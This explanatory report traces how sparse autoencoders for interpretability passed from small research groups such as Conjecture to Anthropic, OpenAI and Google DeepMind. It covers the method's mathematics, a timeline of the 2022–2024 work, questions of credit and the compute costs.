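# Why sparse autoencoders passed from small research groups to frontier AI laboratories

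## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what counts as a laboratory taking one up?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can often name. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its output. A startup team published an unfinished report on the method in December 2022, and a handful of people outside the large companies followed it up. During 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the "frontier laboratories" that train the most capable models, committed their own staff and computers to it.

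Other safety ideas from small groups (startups, nonprofits, fellowship projects, independent researchers) did not get the same reception. One possible explanation is that SAEs took few resources to try, had metrics that showed progress, and suited research the laboratories were already doing. Testing this explanation requires a basic understanding of what SAEs do and a definition of "taking up" strict enough that evidence could show a laboratory had not done so.

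### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes new activations from the previous ones. A list of 512 activations also defines a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space, so one can describe directions in that space.

In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first paper on SAEs, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron in an older image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers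 call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active.

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. It can match a single neuron, but it usually combines many. Bricken and colleagues closely examined one feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Twenty-seven neurons contribute to the direction with a weight of 0.1 or more. The neuron that most closely tracks the feature responds to a mix of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at individual neurons would have missed the feature.

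The usual explanation for this mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mix of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, so they were not all at right angles. Where directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in others, an effect called interference. Interference does little harm if features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the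 small false readings.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition also doesn't account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two features, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. Partly for this reason, the Anthropic team gave up on training language models whose neurons would each represent a single feature,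 which left the option of analyzing models after training.

### The autoencoder itself

Dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of directions (the dictionary) such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them. Neuroscientists used it long before anyone applied it to language models. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions give the same point. Requiring that only a few directions be active at a time narrows the choice, but the exact problem is still NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

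An SAE is a fast approximation. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it has one hidden layer, with one hidden unit for each feature:

```
encoder:   f(x) = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )
decoder:   x̂ = b_d + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + ... + f_m(x) d_m,   each d_i of length 1
loss:      ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ ( |f_1(x)| + |f_2(x)| + ... + |f_m(x)| )
```

Here x is one activation vector from the language model and m is the number of features. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_d, multiplies by a matrix W_e to get one number per feature, adds a second offset b_e, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A negative entry in b_e sets a threshold, so the feature stays at zero unless its number is large enough to exceed it. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_i by the encoder's output for that feature and adds the results to give x̂, the rebuilt vector.

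Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets and the directions until the loss is small on average, over 8 billion activation vectors in Anthropic's case. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. With this term alone, the SAE could use hundreds of features for every token. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity and so pushes most features to exactly zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Every direction must have length 1 because otherwise, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller. The SAE in that paper omits b_d and uses one shared matrix for encoder and decoder, which halves the memory it needs.

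Researchers work out what a feature stands for after training, from the texts on which it is active, because no term in the loss measures meaning. They choose m, the number of features, before training. For a layer of 512 neurons, the Anthropic team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and did most of its analysis on one with 4,096.

### An example by hand

Take an activation space with two dimensions and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

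```
d_1 = (1, 0)     d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)     d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If both offsets are zero and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, then f(x) = ReLU(Dᵀx), where the columns of D are the three directions. Each feature's activity is then the dot product of x with its direction, or zero if that product is negative.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 2. Then x = (2, 0), the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and the encoder returns (2, 0, 0). The decoder gives 2d_1 = (2, 0), which is exactly x. The three features share two dimensions, but the reconstruction is still exact because the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero.

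If feature 1 is active at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, then x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87). The dot product of x with d_1 is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, with d_2 it is −1 + 1 = 0, and with d_3 it is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The encoder therefore returns (1.5, 0, 0), which misses feature 2 and gives feature 1 a strength of 1.5 instead of 2. The squared error is 0.75, compared with a squared length of 3 for x.

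The lost feature is still present in x. Of all the non-negative mixtures that produce this point, (2, 1, 0) has the smallest total, so a slower method that searched for the smallest total would find it. No choice of matrix lets a ReLU encoder do that in a single pass for every pair of features. Bricken and colleagues knowingly accepted this weakness because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like the model's own layers, so it should have about the same power.

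The SAE's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one feature is active, at least one other is active too in about 2% of cases. If each is active 50% of the time, that rises to 75%, and the SAE is wrong most of the time. The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength even when that feature is active alone. With λ = 0.2, the loss in the first case is lowest at a strength of 1.9, slightly below the true value of 2.

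### Degrees of uptake

In this report, a laboratory takes up a method when it puts its own staff and computing power into the method and applies it to its own models. People also use "adopted" to mean much less than this, and occasionally more.

Citation takes the least effort and shows that somebody at the laboratory read the work. Replication takes more time, though it may need only one person. Neel Nanda, who later spoke as head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, trained an SAE on an open one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with Anthropic's paper, that the core results seemed to hold. He wrote as an outside researcher, so his replication does not show a laboratory's commitment. Anthropic's own 2023 study meets the definition at the low end. The paper lists 24 authors, which is a serious commitment of staff, but it studied a one-layer model of no practical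 use.

A laboratory has more clearly taken up SAEs when it runs them on production models, the ones that customers or outside developers use. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its commercial model Claude, strengthened it, and briefly offered the resulting model to the public. Nanda's team trained and released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for Google's openly available model Gemma 2.

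The most demanding degree of adoption is use in release decisions, where what researchers find with an SAE affects whether a laboratory releases a model or which safeguards it adds. Evidence of this use has to come from the safety documents that accompany a release or from the people who made the decision, because a research paper cannot establish it.

A laboratory can also take up SAEs and later turn to other methods. In Nanda and Clymer's *White-box Methods for AI Control*, the transcript of a public conversation, Joshua Clymer of the nonprofit Redwood Research asks whether Nanda's team gave up on SAEs, and Nanda answers, "Basically." He adds that the team still counts them among its tools but no longer focuses on them. That reversal bears on whether the method was any good, but the team did commit people and computers to SAEs, and the reason it did so still needs explaining.

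### Three conditions, and where they come from

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the combination of low cost, numerical measures and fit explains why the laboratories took up SAEs. This explanation combines what participants have written and said, mostly about one condition at a time, so it deserves caution.

A first trial has a low cost if a few people can get a first result without a large computing budget. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the technique is a pain to train but "ultimately not that hard or that complicated", and that interpretability needs unusually little computing power because nobody has to train a language model. Bricken and colleagues say they started with a one-layer model partly because small dictionaries need little compute. This condition covers only the first trial, and Nanda also describes SAEs for large models as expensive.

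Numerical measures of success let researchers check whether a new version is better than the last. Nanda says that researchers can optimise for sparsity because "sparse" has an exact definition, whereas "interpretable" has no clear one. The Anthropic team's account supports this less well. Bricken and colleagues say that they looked for a single number to guide their work, found none satisfactory, and relied instead on a mixture of rough indicators and reading features by eye. The numbers can also be good when the features are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests on artificial data in which three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The hypothesis requires only that numbers existed and that researchers could improve them, not that they measured the right thing.

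The most direct evidence is for fit with an existing research programme. Anthropic's interpretability team named dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with superposition when it published its toy models. A year later, Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the interpretability agenda would now depend on solving a hard problem of engineering and scale, in which frontier laboratories "have significant expertise". They gave this as a reason for optimism, and it also matches the third condition almost exactly.

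### Rogers's attributes

The three conditions closely resemble parts of an older theory. In his 1962 book on the diffusion of innovations, Everett Rogers proposed that how quickly people adopt something new depends on how they perceive five of its attributes. *Diffusion of Innovations*, a review of the theory by El Malouf and Bahemia (2023), defines these as relative advantage (it seems better than what it replaces), compatibility (it fits the adopter's values, experience and needs), complexity (it seems hard to understand or use), trialability (people can try it on a limited basis) and observability (others can see the results). Complexity slows adoption, and the other four speed it up.

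The low cost of a first trial roughly corresponds to trialability, and fit with a research programme is a narrow kind of compatibility. Numerical measures match observability less well, since Golden Gate Claude was highly observable but included no numerical measure. Later researchers divided observability into visibility and result demonstrability. *New Integrated Model Approach to Understand the Factors That Drive Electronic Health Record Portal Adoption* cites studies in which demonstrability better predicted whether people intend to use a technology, particularly in health care. Demonstrability is closer to the second condition, though a patient portal is very different from a research method.

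None of the three conditions corresponds to Rogers's relative advantage, which may explain much of the adoption. If SAE features were much easier to interpret than neurons, as researchers in 2023 had reason to think, a laboratory might have tried them even if that took a lot of resources. Rogers's theory also cannot serve as proof, because it describes rates of adoption across many adopters, and here there are only three, each of which could watch the others.

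That last point matters because, on El Malouf and Bahemia's account, people often judge an innovation by the opinion of near peers who have already adopted it, and give less weight to expert research. Many near peers were involved in the spread of SAEs. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he was mentoring. agarriga makes this remark in passing, offers no evidence for it, and is describing the field at large. It would be a poor explanation of Anthropic's early work, because that team had its own reasons, but it is harder to dismiss for Google DeepMind, where Nanda led the team in question. Similarly, in health services research, *Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* uses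 a model from a large systematic review in which the innovation is only one of six interacting components. The others include the adopters, the organisation around them, and communication and influence.

A better test than participants' memories is a method that was cheap, measurable and well suited to a laboratory's programme but came from people with no ties to a laboratory. If those three conditions are what counts, laboratories should have adopted it anyway. Nearly everyone quoted on SAEs worked on them, and El Malouf and Bahemia list faulty recall and a bias towards assuming that an innovation deserved to spread among the standing criticisms of diffusion research.

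## Did the laboratories get the idea from small groups or reach it themselves?

The startup team that first reported using SAEs to address superposition had ties to Anthropic. They took their question from an Anthropic paper and thanked an Anthropic researcher for comments on their draft. Within six months, that researcher had repeated their main experiment. The adoption of SAEs is therefore weak evidence about whether a laboratory will adopt a method from people it has no ties to.

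It is also hard to say who had "the idea", because there were several. Different people were the first to think of applying dictionary learning to a network's activations, to choose an autoencoder for the job, and to show that the features it finds in a language model are meaningful.

### Before 2022

Neuroscientists usually call dictionary learning "sparse coding". In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for photographs of natural scenes, and its elements resembled the edge detectors in the brain's visual cortex. Researchers in machine learning later applied similar methods to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Bricken and colleagues cite five such papers, including one in which Subramanian and colleagues already used a sparse autoencoder.

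In 2021 Yun and colleagues moved on to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and applied dictionary learning to one with 12 layers. Their dictionary had fewer directions than the activation space had dimensions, so it could not list all the features of a network in superposition.

So neither the laboratories nor the small groups invented the method. What researchers lacked was a strong reason to look for more directions than dimensions, and Anthropic's toy-models paper supplied one in September 2022. Its authors wanted a complete list of a model's features. With such a list, researchers could argue that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and might also catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. Superposition stood in the way, and they named three strategies for dealing with it:

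- train models that have no superposition in the first place;
- take an ordinary model and find its features afterwards with dictionary learning;
- mix the two, for example by training a model with less superposition and then decoding what remains.

They expected all of these to be very difficult in large models.

### Conjecture's answer

Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety startup Conjecture tried the second strategy. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* opens with Anthropic's results and presents the work as a search for a method for identifying the features Anthropic had described.

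The team built artificial activations from feature directions they had chosen, with twice as many directions as dimensions. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and let some tend to occur together. They then trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty and compared its directions with the true ones. The autoencoder recovered the true directions over a nearly tenfold range of penalty strengths, and it recovered almost all of them even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary.

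This slightly surprised the team, because an autoencoder could in principle rebuild the data well from the wrong directions. Neither they nor a couple of other researchers they had talked to knew in advance that it wouldn't. Their main message was that "no fancy sparse coding methods are needed", at least for artificial data.

The results on a real language model were weak. The team trained a small six-layer model (Bricken and colleagues describe it as having one layer, apparently by mistake) and applied the same diagnostics to its activations. The plots differed so much from those for artificial data that the team couldn't tell whether the SAE had found real features. They published anyway, so that others could work on the problem in parallel, but left out the code.

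They were not committed to the method either. They worried that it would cost too much on large models, and they wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive". Anthropic had been trying to build such models and came to the opposite conclusion.

The Conjecture team did a little more work in 2023, most of it in January and February, according to *Minor sparse coding update* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge). They trained a tiny language model with only 64 neurons in the layer they studied, and this time the plots for the model looked much more like those for artificial data. Sharkey published these results on 30 April in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023) and said that the team had not had much time for the project. By June, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had all left Conjecture.

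### Why Anthropic had a gap to fill

Before the toy-models work led to dictionary learning, Anthropic's interpretability team had put considerable effort into aligning features with individual neurons. For this purpose, it designed an activation function called SoLU to replace the nonlinear step in a network's layers. SoLU increased the number of interpretable neurons, but apparently made other neurons harder to interpret.

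In another attempt, which looked more promising at first, Jermyn and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial compression task. They found that strongly polysemantic and strongly monosemantic solutions could reach the same loss (a monosemantic neuron responds to a single thing). A change in training might therefore steer a network towards the more readable monosemantic solution without making it perform worse. Later work on more realistic tasks suggested that the equal loss was specific to the task they had chosen.

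The team had expected models without superposition to perform much worse than ordinary ones. They were willing to accept that because even a bad model with readable neurons would have been useful for research. They had not expected neurons to stay polysemantic after superposition was gone. Brian Chen trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time. Features can't share a combination of neurons when only one is active, so these models had no superposition, yet their neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

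Chen's one-neuron counterexample shows why. The neuron can only sort the four features, A to D, into two groups, and the network then guesses evenly among the tokens in the group. The network does better when the neuron fires on two features (a loss of 0.69) than on one (0.82), because a neuron that fires half the time gives one bit of information about which feature is present, while one that fires a quarter of the time gives about 0.81 bits. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so the extra information lowers it whether or not the neuron has a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues argue that the same pressure exists in larger networks with very sparse activity, because one can look only at the cases where a given neuron fires and ask again whether the network would do better if that neuron stood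 for one feature or several.

With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the two options tie. An even guess among k tokens then costs 1 − 1/k:

```
neuron fires on A only:      ¼ · 0 + ¾ · ⅔  =  0.5
neuron fires on A and B:     ½ · ½ + ½ · ½  =  0.5
```

Nobody trains language models on squared error, so this doesn't make the first strategy work. But researchers do use squared error to train an SAE on activations from an already trained model. The pressure that made the sparse architectures fail is therefore absent, or at least much weaker, in SAE training.

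A toy model with one neuron can't prove that every sparse architecture will fail, and Chen's trained models are the better evidence. Still, the team used strong language about a route they had once considered the cleanest, calling it "fundamentally non-viable".

That left dictionary learning, where textbook methods typically search step by step for the best combination of directions for each data point. The Anthropic team tried several of these methods and found significant overfitting. They chose the SAE partly because it could handle billions of data points, and partly because of the worry, described earlier, that a stronger method might find features that the model itself can't use.

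Some experimental evidence supports that worry. Aidan Ewart, who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, reported it in a comment on Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). Ewart said Anthropic had found that dictionaries trained with FISTA, one of the iterative methods, worked less well than SAEs even though they rebuilt activations more accurately at the same sparsity.

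Anthropic had lost its preferred strategy, and the standard tools for the next one didn't work well. Conjecture's report provided evidence that a much simpler tool could work in a case where the right answer was known. Bricken and colleagues don't give the order of these events at Anthropic, so the report may have prompted the change of direction or only confirmed it.

### Two projects in 2023

On 24 May 2023, Bricken and six colleagues published a short note, "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Outside Anthropic, a small follow-up team supervised by Sharkey was starting on the same problem. Its members were Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith, Robert Huben and Ewart. Many of the dates below come from posts that link to Conjecture's report.

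| Date | Who | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Anthropic | Toy-models paper with three strategies against superposition |
| December 2022 | Conjecture | An SAE recovers known features from artificial data |
| 30 April 2023 | Sharkey | Better results on a minuscule language model |
| 24 May 2023 | Anthropic | Note on dictionary learning |
| 2 June 2023 | Follow-up team | Replication on artificial data, with public code |
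| 16 June 2023 | Follow-up team | Replication on small transformers |
| 5 July 2023 | Follow-up team | Tentative report of over 600 monosemantic features in a small language model |
| 17 July 2023 | Follow-up team | Automated scores favour SAE features over alternatives |
| September 2023 | Follow-up team | Paper by Cunningham and colleagues |
| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic | *Towards Monosemanticity* |

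Anthropic can't have copied the idea after seeing the results of Cunningham's team, because the team's first replication came out nine days after Anthropic's May note. By then Bricken had also replicated Conjecture's artificial-data result at Anthropic. This is the firmest evidence that the idea passed directly from the startup to the laboratory, since he repeated the experiment rather than only reading about it. But it doesn't show that he needed the report to think of SAEs.

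The follow-up team in turn borrowed from the laboratories. Smith first found readable features in one layer of a six-layer model, including one for dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. He then moved to the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Cunningham tested whether such features were easier to interpret than neurons, using an OpenAI technique in which one language model writes explanations of another model's neurons. By mid-2023, a few researchers outside the laboratories were applying a startup's method and OpenAI's test to a problem that Anthropic had defined.

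Huben compared the two projects three days after Anthropic's paper came out. Both teams used the same basic kind of SAE but otherwise made quite different choices. Cunningham's team worked on the residual streams of two publicly available models, one with 6 layers and 70 million parameters and the other with 24 layers and 410 million. Anthropic worked on the neurons of a one-layer model that it had probably trained for the purpose, which Huben estimates had about 13 million parameters. Anthropic also reset hidden units that had stopped responding to anything during training, which Cunningham's team did not do.

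These differences are roughly what one would expect if two teams had started from the same short report and worked out the details independently. Huben thought both teams had been pleasantly surprised to learn about each other. Anthropic's paper covered only a one-layer model, so when Bricken and colleagues argued that SAEs might work on larger ones, they pointed to Cunningham's results alongside unpublished results of their own.

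### Who deserves credit?

Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's team at Conjecture "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", while their own investigation was exploring it as only one of several approaches in parallel. A laboratory gains little by crediting a startup in this way, which makes the statement more credible. The credit is for concentrating on SAEs before Anthropic did, not for introducing Anthropic to them.

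The contributions section of the same paper suggests an internal source. It credits Bricken with first implementing SAEs at Anthropic and arguing for them. Many of the authors had also tried SAEs and older dictionary methods on toy problems and small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The section has no dates, so some of this may have happened before December 2022.

Bricken learned about sparse coding independently of Conjecture. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that he had worked on sparsity in artificial networks as a graduate student, inspired by the brain. At a conference he happened to join a group that included Tristan Hume of Anthropic, whose team was then working on SoLU. He sent Hume drafts of his paper, became Hume's resident (a trainee researcher) and later joined Anthropic full-time. During the same period he worked on sparse coding at Berkeley with Olshausen,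 the neuroscientist from the 1996 paper. Bricken described his research and the interpretability team's as "running in parallel".

Bricken also influenced Conjecture, whose team thanked him for comments and was already building on his work. A 2022 paper by Bricken and others claimed that denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove noise from their input, develop sparse features. The Conjecture team tested this claim in an appendix and found that these networks also recovered the true directions. The 2022 paper is almost certainly *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, which Bricken lists on his website with Olshausen as a co-author.

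Huben says that both Anthropic and his own team followed Conjecture's lead, but that he doesn't know how directly Conjecture's report inspired Anthropic. He was working with Sharkey at the time, so he was in a better position to know than most.

Accounts further from the research tend to leave out the small groups. In its *Interpretability info sheet*, Anthropic tells general readers that its team "pioneered the use of" dictionary learning to look inside AI models, which is misleading as a claim about the method, though fair if it refers to very large models. Even on LessWrong, the forum where Conjecture had published, one reader mistook the outside work for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, and withdrew the remark when Sharkey pointed out the dates. People who judge small groups by the credit they receive a few years later will probably underrate them.

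### Was it a multiple discovery?

Historians of science call it multiple discovery when several people reach the same result independently at about the same time. One commenter on Huben's post saw the two 2023 papers as an example. On this reading, many teams were racing for easy results, and no single team was essential.

The Cunningham team and Anthropic did not arrive at the idea independently. Both began with Anthropic's account of superposition and knew Conjecture's report, and four of the Cunningham paper's five authors commented on Anthropic's draft before it came out. The agreement between the two papers is still useful as a replication, because the teams used different models and different code.

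The case for multiple discovery is stronger a year earlier. Conjecture's team cites Whittington and colleagues (2022), who drew on a different literature, about separating the independent causes behind a set of data. Whittington's group had shown on its own that autoencoders recover the true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negative activity, both of which Conjecture's experiments also imposed. Together with the older word-embedding work and Bricken's research, this suggests that by late 2022 several people who had not read Conjecture's report could easily have reached the idea.

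Anthropic named dictionary learning as an option in September 2022, but some time later it was still dividing its effort among several strategies. Conjecture's most valuable contribution may have been to give Anthropic a reason to concentrate on dictionary learning.

### How much sooner did it happen?

After both 2023 papers had appeared, Sharkey reviewed Conjecture's report and guessed that it had put Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He said that this "feels like a win".

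Estimates of how much sooner Anthropic published its October 2023 paper because of Conjecture's report range from about three days to four months. Three days is almost no difference, while four months means Anthropic would otherwise have published in about February 2024.

Sharkey had some incentive to give high figures, because in the same review he uses the two follow-up projects to defend Conjecture's criticized policy of publishing quick, rough results. His figures are modest despite this, which makes them more believable. But he was guessing about decisions inside a company where he did not work.

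Bricken's account supports the lower half of the range. He recalls that when he joined Anthropic's interpretability team, it had five people and many ideas, and needed someone to carry them out with careful experiments and quick feedback. If execution was the bottleneck, another outside idea would have saved little time. The team had an expert in sparse coding, a list of strategies that included dictionary learning, and a failed alternative, so it would probably have tried an autoencoder before long.

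The argument for the upper half starts with people's doubts about the simple method. An expert in sparse coding might well have kept trying to fix the more sophisticated algorithms, which were known to be stronger. Conjecture's experiment, which required no work from Anthropic, showed that the crude version recovered the right answer. Without that result, a team of Anthropic's size could plausibly have spent a few months on the wrong algorithm.

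It seems reasonable that Anthropic saved several weeks to a few months. The field as a whole probably saved more time, which Sharkey's figure leaves out. Cunningham's team set out to replicate Conjecture's report, improved on it and was supervised by one of the report's authors, so their paper might not exist without it. Without the paper, Anthropic would have had less evidence that SAEs worked beyond a single layer, and other researchers would have waited until October 2023 for a convincing demonstration on a language model.

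### A fit that was partly made to order

Anthropic's own statements support fit with an existing research programme more directly than any other condition. But Conjecture's work fitted Anthropic's programme so closely because the team had taken their problem from it. They used Anthropic's terms, tried one of Anthropic's three strategies, and asked someone connected to Anthropic's team to read the draft. No manager at Anthropic had to search through outside proposals to find one that matched.

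It may still be true that a laboratory can build quickly only on work that suits what it is doing, however the match came about. But in this case the laboratory's influence on the small group explains both the choice of method and the later uptake, so we can't treat fit as an independent cause. The fit also coincided with personal contact, and the chronology doesn't rule out that Anthropic took the result seriously more because Bricken knew the authors than because the subject matched its own work.

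The match also depended on timing. When the toy-models paper appeared, Anthropic's team still believed that they could train models without superposition and considered this the cleanest approach. If it had worked, SAEs might have remained a minor option, even though they would have taken just as little compute and been just as relevant to superposition. Knowing a laboratory's research programme is therefore not enough to predict what it will take up. One would also need to know where the programme is stuck, which outsiders often learn only when the laboratory publishes its failures. Anthropic explained the failure of its sparse architectures in October 2023, ten months after Conjecture's report.

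Conjecture's team had ended their report by leaning towards models without superposition. Anthropic kept the method but chose the opposite strategy, because by then it had evidence of its own. This selectivity somewhat weakens the suspicion that Anthropic was simply following a fashion, at least at the start.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

That suspicion is harder to dismiss for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which published their work after Anthropic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first progress update, which linked to Conjecture's report, on 19 April 2024. OpenAI published its work on SAEs for GPT-4 in June.

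Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had known about Anthropic's results since at least October 2023. Anthropic invited several external researchers who had seen preliminary results to comment on them. One was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose replication of the main findings appeared with Anthropic's paper. The authors also thanked Steven Bills, first author of OpenAI's paper on automated explanations of neurons, for detailed comments on the draft.

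DeepMind and OpenAI both invested in SAEs before anybody had publicly shown that they worked on a production model. Anthropic did so in May 2024, when it announced SAEs with as many as 34 million features, trained on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. DeepMind's update had come out the month before. OpenAI's paper came out about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, which is too short a time for a project on GPT-4, so its researchers must have started earlier. When the two laboratories committed, they had Anthropic's earlier results on one layer, Cunningham's on models of up to 410 million parameters, and Nanda's replication.

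It is less clear why OpenAI and DeepMind took up SAEs than why Anthropic did. OpenAI had a plausible research reason. Its researchers had built a tool for explaining neurons, and many neurons turned out to have no simple explanation. SAE features were an obvious next thing to explain, and Cunningham's team had already shown that they scored better than neurons on OpenAI's own test. At DeepMind, Nanda had already seen the method work in his own replication. But these facts are also consistent with both labs imitating Anthropic, which had made SAEs the centre of its interpretability work. A rival team would have needed a good reason to ignore them.

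The small groups' influence was less direct here. They had helped Anthropic and supplied independent evidence, but after October 2023 Anthropic did most of the persuading. Later the laboratories learned from one another. In a note on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic confirmed that two newer SAE designs, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, clearly improved on its own design.

### The people who moved

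Three people who commented on Anthropic's October 2023 paper as outsiders soon worked at the company. The paper thanks Hoagy Cunningham, Jonathan Marcus and Anna Golubeva for their comments, and all three are listed as authors in the April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Cunningham and Golubeva are credited there with a section on research by other groups.

Before joining Anthropic, Cunningham had used a language model to test whether SAE features were interpretable, and he continued much the same work there. In the August 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he and two colleagues described new tests in which Claude predicted when a feature would be active. The team then used those tests to compare SAE designs from outside researchers with its own standard version. Anthropic had adopted the method and, through Cunningham, gained much of the follow-up team's experience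 with it.

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that perhaps 50 people in the world had full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Its own team had 17 of them, about a third, and had hired ten people during 2023. In a field this small, many of the outsiders working on a laboratory's problem are also its likely next recruits. That gives them a reason to choose problems the laboratory cares about, which would bring their work closer to its programme without anybody planning it.

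Bricken's arrival can explain why Anthropic took up SAEs, unlike the arrivals of Cunningham, Marcus and Golubeva, who came after the decision. He had a background in sparse coding and became the method's first advocate on the team. By his own account, a chance conversation led him to Anthropic. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would probably have applied anyway, but at least a year later. If so, his meeting with Hume may have brought SAEs to Anthropic earlier by more than four months, the top of Sharkey's range.

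## What did it cost to try, and what did it cost to scale?

Cunningham did his first work on SAEs outside the frontier laboratories, on donated computers. He and his colleagues report that a single training run took under an hour on one A40, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Nine months later, OpenAI published an SAE for GPT-4 that was far too big for one GPU, so its engineers had split the training 512 ways.

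A few people with little computing power could find out whether SAEs worked at all. Testing them on a production model took far more computing power, as well as access that no outsider had.

### What the first experiments needed

Conjecture's test on artificial data needed no language model. For the second half of its report, the team trained a six-layer model with about 31 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and saved roughly 15 million activation vectors from it. The experiment was tiny by a frontier laboratory's standards, but Conjecture still found that it took a lot of compute for its size, because the SAEs were many times larger than the layers under study.

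Cunningham's team did not have to train a language model, because EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had already trained the Pythia models on 300 billion tokens and released them for free. The team ran these models on public text, saved the activations from a chosen layer, and trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million of those activation vectors, making one to three passes through the data.

A small dictionary was also enough to test whether SAE features made sense, which took only training the dictionary and examining a sample of its features. When Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, the features were about equally interpretable in all of them, even where there were fewer features than dimensions. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they explained more of what the model was doing. The team's main comparison with other methods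 used 150 features from each method.

Outside funders paid for much of this work. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computers through EleutherAI, and an OpenAI programme for outside researchers gave credits for the language-model queries used to score the features. Two of the five authors had grants from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. An hour on one GPU costs very little compared with a salary, so the largest expense was probably several people's time over a few months.

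### A rough calculation

The published sizes are enough for an estimate of the computation. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to compute the output, and four to work out how each weight should change. An SAE has one matrix for the encoder and one for the decoder, so

```
weights     =  2 × inputs × features
operations  ≈  6 × weights × tokens
```

An SAE with 512 inputs and 2,048 features is about the scale of the work on the smaller Pythia model. In *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben puts his team's training set at 10 million tokens, so training would take an estimated 6 × 2.1 million × 10 million operations, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. (The formula also holds for the single shared matrix of Cunningham's team, because each token passes through it twice.) Anthropic's largest dictionary in 2023 had 131,072 features and trained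 on 8 billion activation vectors, which comes to about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about 50,000 times as many, from 64 times as many features and 800 times as many tokens.

Getting the activations also requires running the language model. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, excluding the parameters that only translate between tokens and activations. Huben counts 19 million remaining parameters for the smaller Pythia model and 300 million for the larger, and estimates about 200,000 for Anthropic's one-layer model.

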